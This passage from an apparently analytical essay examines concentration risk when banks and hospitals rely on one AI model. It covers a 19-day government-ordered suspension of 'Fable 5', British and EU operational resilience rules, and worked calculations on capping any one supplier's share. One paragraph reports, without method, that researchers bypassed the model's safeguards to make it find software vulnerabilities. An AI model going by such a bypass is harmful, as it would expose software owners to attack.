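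Firms also depend on suppliers for much of what they know about the risk. For highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81% relied on the suppliers' assurances and contract terms, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). A good contract may entitle the bank to compensation after a failure, but it doesn't provide extra analysts to do the system's work.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

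In June 2026, a US government order showed that customers who depend on one AI model can all lose it at once. On 9 June, Anthropic had released a model in two versions, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using either version, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

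The models were working normally when they were suspended. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Whoever was right, a customer could not have predicted the suspension by testing the model's accuracy or studying its past outages.

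The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, though customers who used it through other companies' clouds waited longer. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back earlier, after the government gave its approval on 26 June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) describes them as about 100 operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. A hospital in another country would not have been in that group.

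Nineteen days is far longer than most organisations plan for. A supplier that promises 99.9% availability can be down for just under nine hours a year, so a 19-day suspension would use up 52 years of that allowance. In the hospital example with 500 critical decisions an hour, the largest safe share was 20% for an eight-hour outage. For a 19-day outage it falls to 10.2%, almost exactly the share that staff could keep handling indefinitely.

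The documented harm to customers was mostly general disruption. NDTV reports interrupted work at many businesses and quotes the head of a software company, who warned that customers lose whole business processes when they lose a model. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* quotes another executive, who said the government had revoked a technology that hundreds of millions of people already used. That number is hard to believe for a model released three days earlier. The same article reports that Indian developers had only recently begun to experiment with it.

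Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the company's other models remained available, so most customers could return to the one they had used the week before. The customers most at risk were those whose software switched automatically to the newest model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check model names, routing and fallback settings for any connection they had overlooked. If a hospital was introducing new versions in stages and had so far done so only for rostering, it would have lost only that function.

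The suspension was therefore a mild test. It would have been much harder if Fable 5 had been in use for a year and Anthropic had retired the older models, or if the order had covered everything the company sold.

Fable 5 was also slightly different when it returned. Anthropic says the new filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A customer who had tested Fable 5 in June would therefore have needed to test it again in July, including cases where Opus 4.8 answered instead.

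### Shared causes outside the model

A second supplier might not have protected customers from this kind of order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6's release to vetted partners. The same government can restrict both American developers, even though they may train their models differently. A model the hospital runs on its own computers is safer in this respect because nobody can switch it off remotely, although the law could still forbid its use.

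Competing products can also rely on the same technical supplier. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file disrupted the network of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Many users lost access to both ChatGPT and Claude for about three hours, although neither model had failed. A hospital that used one as a backup for the other through their public websites could have lost both. To spot this risk, it would have had to check how each product reached its users, as well as who made it.

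The Bank of England and the FCA run the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a forum on such risks whose members come from industry and other outside bodies. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members identified suppliers' updates, often made at short notice, as a possible source of correlated risk. They also noted that fast, autonomous systems with shared dependencies could fail together within and between firms, even where the underlying models differ. For some high-risk uses, they suggested circuit breakers, which automatically stop a system under conditions the firm sets in advance.

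### What British rules require

The FCA does not plan new rules for AI and expects firms to apply existing ones, as National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) explains. The most relevant are the operational resilience rules, which require a bank or insurer to identify its important services, such as payments, and set a limit on tolerable disruption to each. This limit, called an impact tolerance, includes a maximum length of time. The firm must then identify the people, technology and suppliers that each service relies on, and test whether it could stay within the limit during a severe but plausible disruption.

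These rules come closer to measuring critical dependence than a survey of AI use does, because they start from the service and the harm customers would suffer if it failed. But they don't require a firm to calculate one AI model's share of the work across all its services. A bank could test the loss of its fraud screening and its complaints handling separately, and pass both tests without discovering that both backup plans rely on the same staff.

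The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. If firms record the cause of each failure and the services it affected, regulators could start to estimate how often failures are linked. Serious joint failures are rare, so near misses would give regulators more data for that estimate.

Other rules apply to the suppliers themselves. Under Britain's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Since January 2025, the regulators' rules have required any designated supplier to manage risks in its own supply chain, control changes to its services, and report serious incidents. It must also regularly test whether it could keep its services running through a severe disruption, and prepare for an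 orderly end to each service.

These duties are well suited to several causes of AI failure. The duty to control changes is meant to prevent bad updates, and the duty to prepare for the end of a service would help customers when a developer retires the model they use. But a supplier has these duties only after the Treasury designates it, however many banks already use its products. If a designated cloud company sold another developer's model, its duty to manage its supply chain might indirectly affect that developer.

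### What European rules require

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It treats suppliers of software and computing much as the British rules do, but covers concentration in more detail. Before a firm signs a contract for a critical or important function, it has to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the firm already has several such contracts with the same supplier or closely connected ones. If so, it has to weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different suppliers.

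The firm also needs an exit plan for each critical or important function that relies on a supplier, and must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The firm must test the systems behind those functions at least once a year. Supervisors require certain firms, chosen partly for their importance, to undergo a simulated cyberattack at least every three years.

EU supervisors can designate suppliers as critical to the whole financial sector, then inspect them and make recommendations. Their first list, published in November 2025, names 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, so supervision of them covers part of the AI model market. Supervisors could add another AI developer if enough financial firms relied on it for critical work.

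| | British regime | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by firms | Severe but plausible disruption to important services | Yearly tests of systems behind critical functions, plus simulated attacks for some firms |
| Leaving a supplier | Exit plans for important outsourced work | Tested exit plans for critical functions |
| Concentration | The Treasury considers how widely firms rely on a supplier | Firms assess it before signing; supervisors assess it for the sector |
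| Maximum share for one supplier | None | None |

Neither regime sets a numerical limit like the one on banks' large exposures. A firm that has assessed its concentration can accept it, provided the firm can justify that decision and meet its other duties.

### How a time limit can act as a ceiling

Even without an explicit ceiling, a firm can work one out from its impact tolerance. Suppose the bank with 12,000 suspicious payments a day decides that none may wait more than two days. The model screens some of the payments, and an unrelated system screens the rest. Without the model, staff have time to screen 3,000 payments a day, in order. The largest safe share for the model depends on how quickly the bank can replace it.

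| Time to install and test a replacement | Largest share of payments on the model |
|---|---|
| 2 days | no limit |
| 3 days | 75% |
| 4 days | 50% |
| 10 days | 31% |
| 19 days | 28% |

The limit on waiting time from the hospital example applies here too, with the replacement time as the length of the outage. A bank that has rehearsed the change and can complete it in four days may put half the work on one model. A bank that has never tried it should probably assume ten days or more. Few firms have tested their exit plans, and without a tested plan a firm has no reliable replacement time from which to calculate the limit on one model's share.

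The calculation covers only visible failures, so the bank would also need a separate limit on wrong decisions, as the hospital did.

### When every customer leaves at once

A firm's exit plan can also fail because other firms have the same plan. Suppose one developer's models handle 30% of a sector's AI work, and its competitors handle the other 70% with enough spare computing power to increase their output by a tenth. If the first developer's models stop, the competitors can take on 7 of the missing 30 percentage points, or less than a quarter. Each firm's plan to switch to a competing developer might work in a test on an ordinary day, but if all the firms switched at once, most would have to wait.

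Members of the AI Consortium raised a similar concern: because computing power and specialist expertise are concentrated in a few companies, firms could be limited in how they respond when a widely used AI service fails. Only a sector-wide test would reveal this problem, because no bank can see how many others have reserved the same backup. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, concluded that rapid advances in the most capable AI had increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures.

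An AI customer could pay a second supplier to reserve computing power for it, as the grid operator pays for reserve capacity, instead of relying on whatever is available. Backups would cost more, but the price would reflect the cost of concentration.

### The dispute over a ceiling

The main economic argument for a ceiling is that a firm doesn't bear all the harm its choice can cause. Each bank may sensibly choose the best model for its own customers, but if most banks choose the same one, a single failure could stop fraud checks across the country and leave customers of every bank with fewer alternatives. No bank can prevent this by changing its own supplier, so each has little incentive to switch. A ceiling would also be easier to enforce than a duty to assess concentration, because a firm can meet that duty with a well-written document.

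Industry bodies tend to favour more choice of AI suppliers. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) reports that techUK, a British trade association, published a paper in November on how competition and a wider choice of AI and cloud suppliers could help financial services grow. Its earlier report, *Agents of Change* (2026), lists concentration in the AI supply chain among the problems firms are working through. More choice makes it easier to leave a supplier, but it doesn't ensure that firms choose different ones. The three largest model providers' share of reported links rose from 18% in 2022 to 44% in 2024 and 54% in 2026, even as developers released many more models.

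The strongest objection to a ceiling is that a few large suppliers may be more reliable than many small ones. Suppose one large supplier fails on one day in 1,000, while each of three smaller ones fails on one day in 300, independently of the others. The sector can give all its work to the large supplier or a third to each of the small ones. The table shows the average percentage of daily work left undone.

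| Work that people and backups can take over | One large supplier | Three smaller suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100% | 0.333% |
| 20% | 0.080% | 0.134% |
| 26% | 0.074% | 0.074% |
| 30% | 0.070% | 0.034% |
| 35% | 0.065% | 0.001% |

If the sector can take over less than 26% of the work, splitting it leaves more work undone on average. Above that level, splitting leaves less undone, and almost none once people and backups can cover a third. A ceiling without enough takeover capacity can therefore do harm. But splitting also reduces the damage from a single failure. With a takeover capacity of 20%, the large supplier's failure leaves 80% of the work undone in one day, while a small supplier's failure leaves 13%. A regulator who feared a collapse of the whole sector might accept more undone work on average to avoid the larger failure.

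A ceiling could also force firms to use a less accurate model. If the hospital group moved half of its model's 35,000 daily decisions to a model that was right 98% of the time instead of 99%, it would make 175 more wrong decisions a day, or about 64,000 a year. Staff would catch some of them, but the extra errors would occur every day, while the benefit would come only when one of the models failed. This objection is weaker when the best models are closer in accuracy.

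A few large suppliers are also easier to supervise than many small ones. A regulator with twenty specialists can examine three companies closely but not fifty. But if regulators suspected a serious fault in a supplier that does most of a sector's work, they would have the same reason to hesitate as hospital staff who can't safely switch off their model.

Tools from several suppliers can form one system, so counting suppliers is also the wrong way to apply a ceiling. Regulators can't tell which tools form one system unless suppliers disclose what their products are built on. According to its minutes, the AI Consortium is working with a financial-sector resilience group on ways to make this supply chain more transparent.

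Regulators would also have to choose between a ceiling for each firm and one for the whole sector. Suppose four unrelated models are available, and no model may do more than 25% of the sector's critical work. If each bank used one model for everything, the failure of one model would stop all the AI work at a quarter of the banks. If each bank divided its work equally among the four, the same failure would stop a quarter of the work at every bank. Both arrangements comply with the sector-wide ceiling and would lose 25% of the sector's work.

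Whether a ceiling for each firm is safer than one for the whole sector depends on who can take over when a model fails. If each bank's staff can cover 15% of its own work, dividing every bank's work among several models leaves 10% of the sector's work undone. If each bank uses only one model, the affected banks can cover only 15% of their work, and 21% of the sector's work remains undone. A ceiling for each firm is therefore safer when staff can't help at other firms. A ceiling for the sector may be enough when customers can quickly switch, for example by paying with a card from another bank, but patients who need urgent treatment often can't switch providers.
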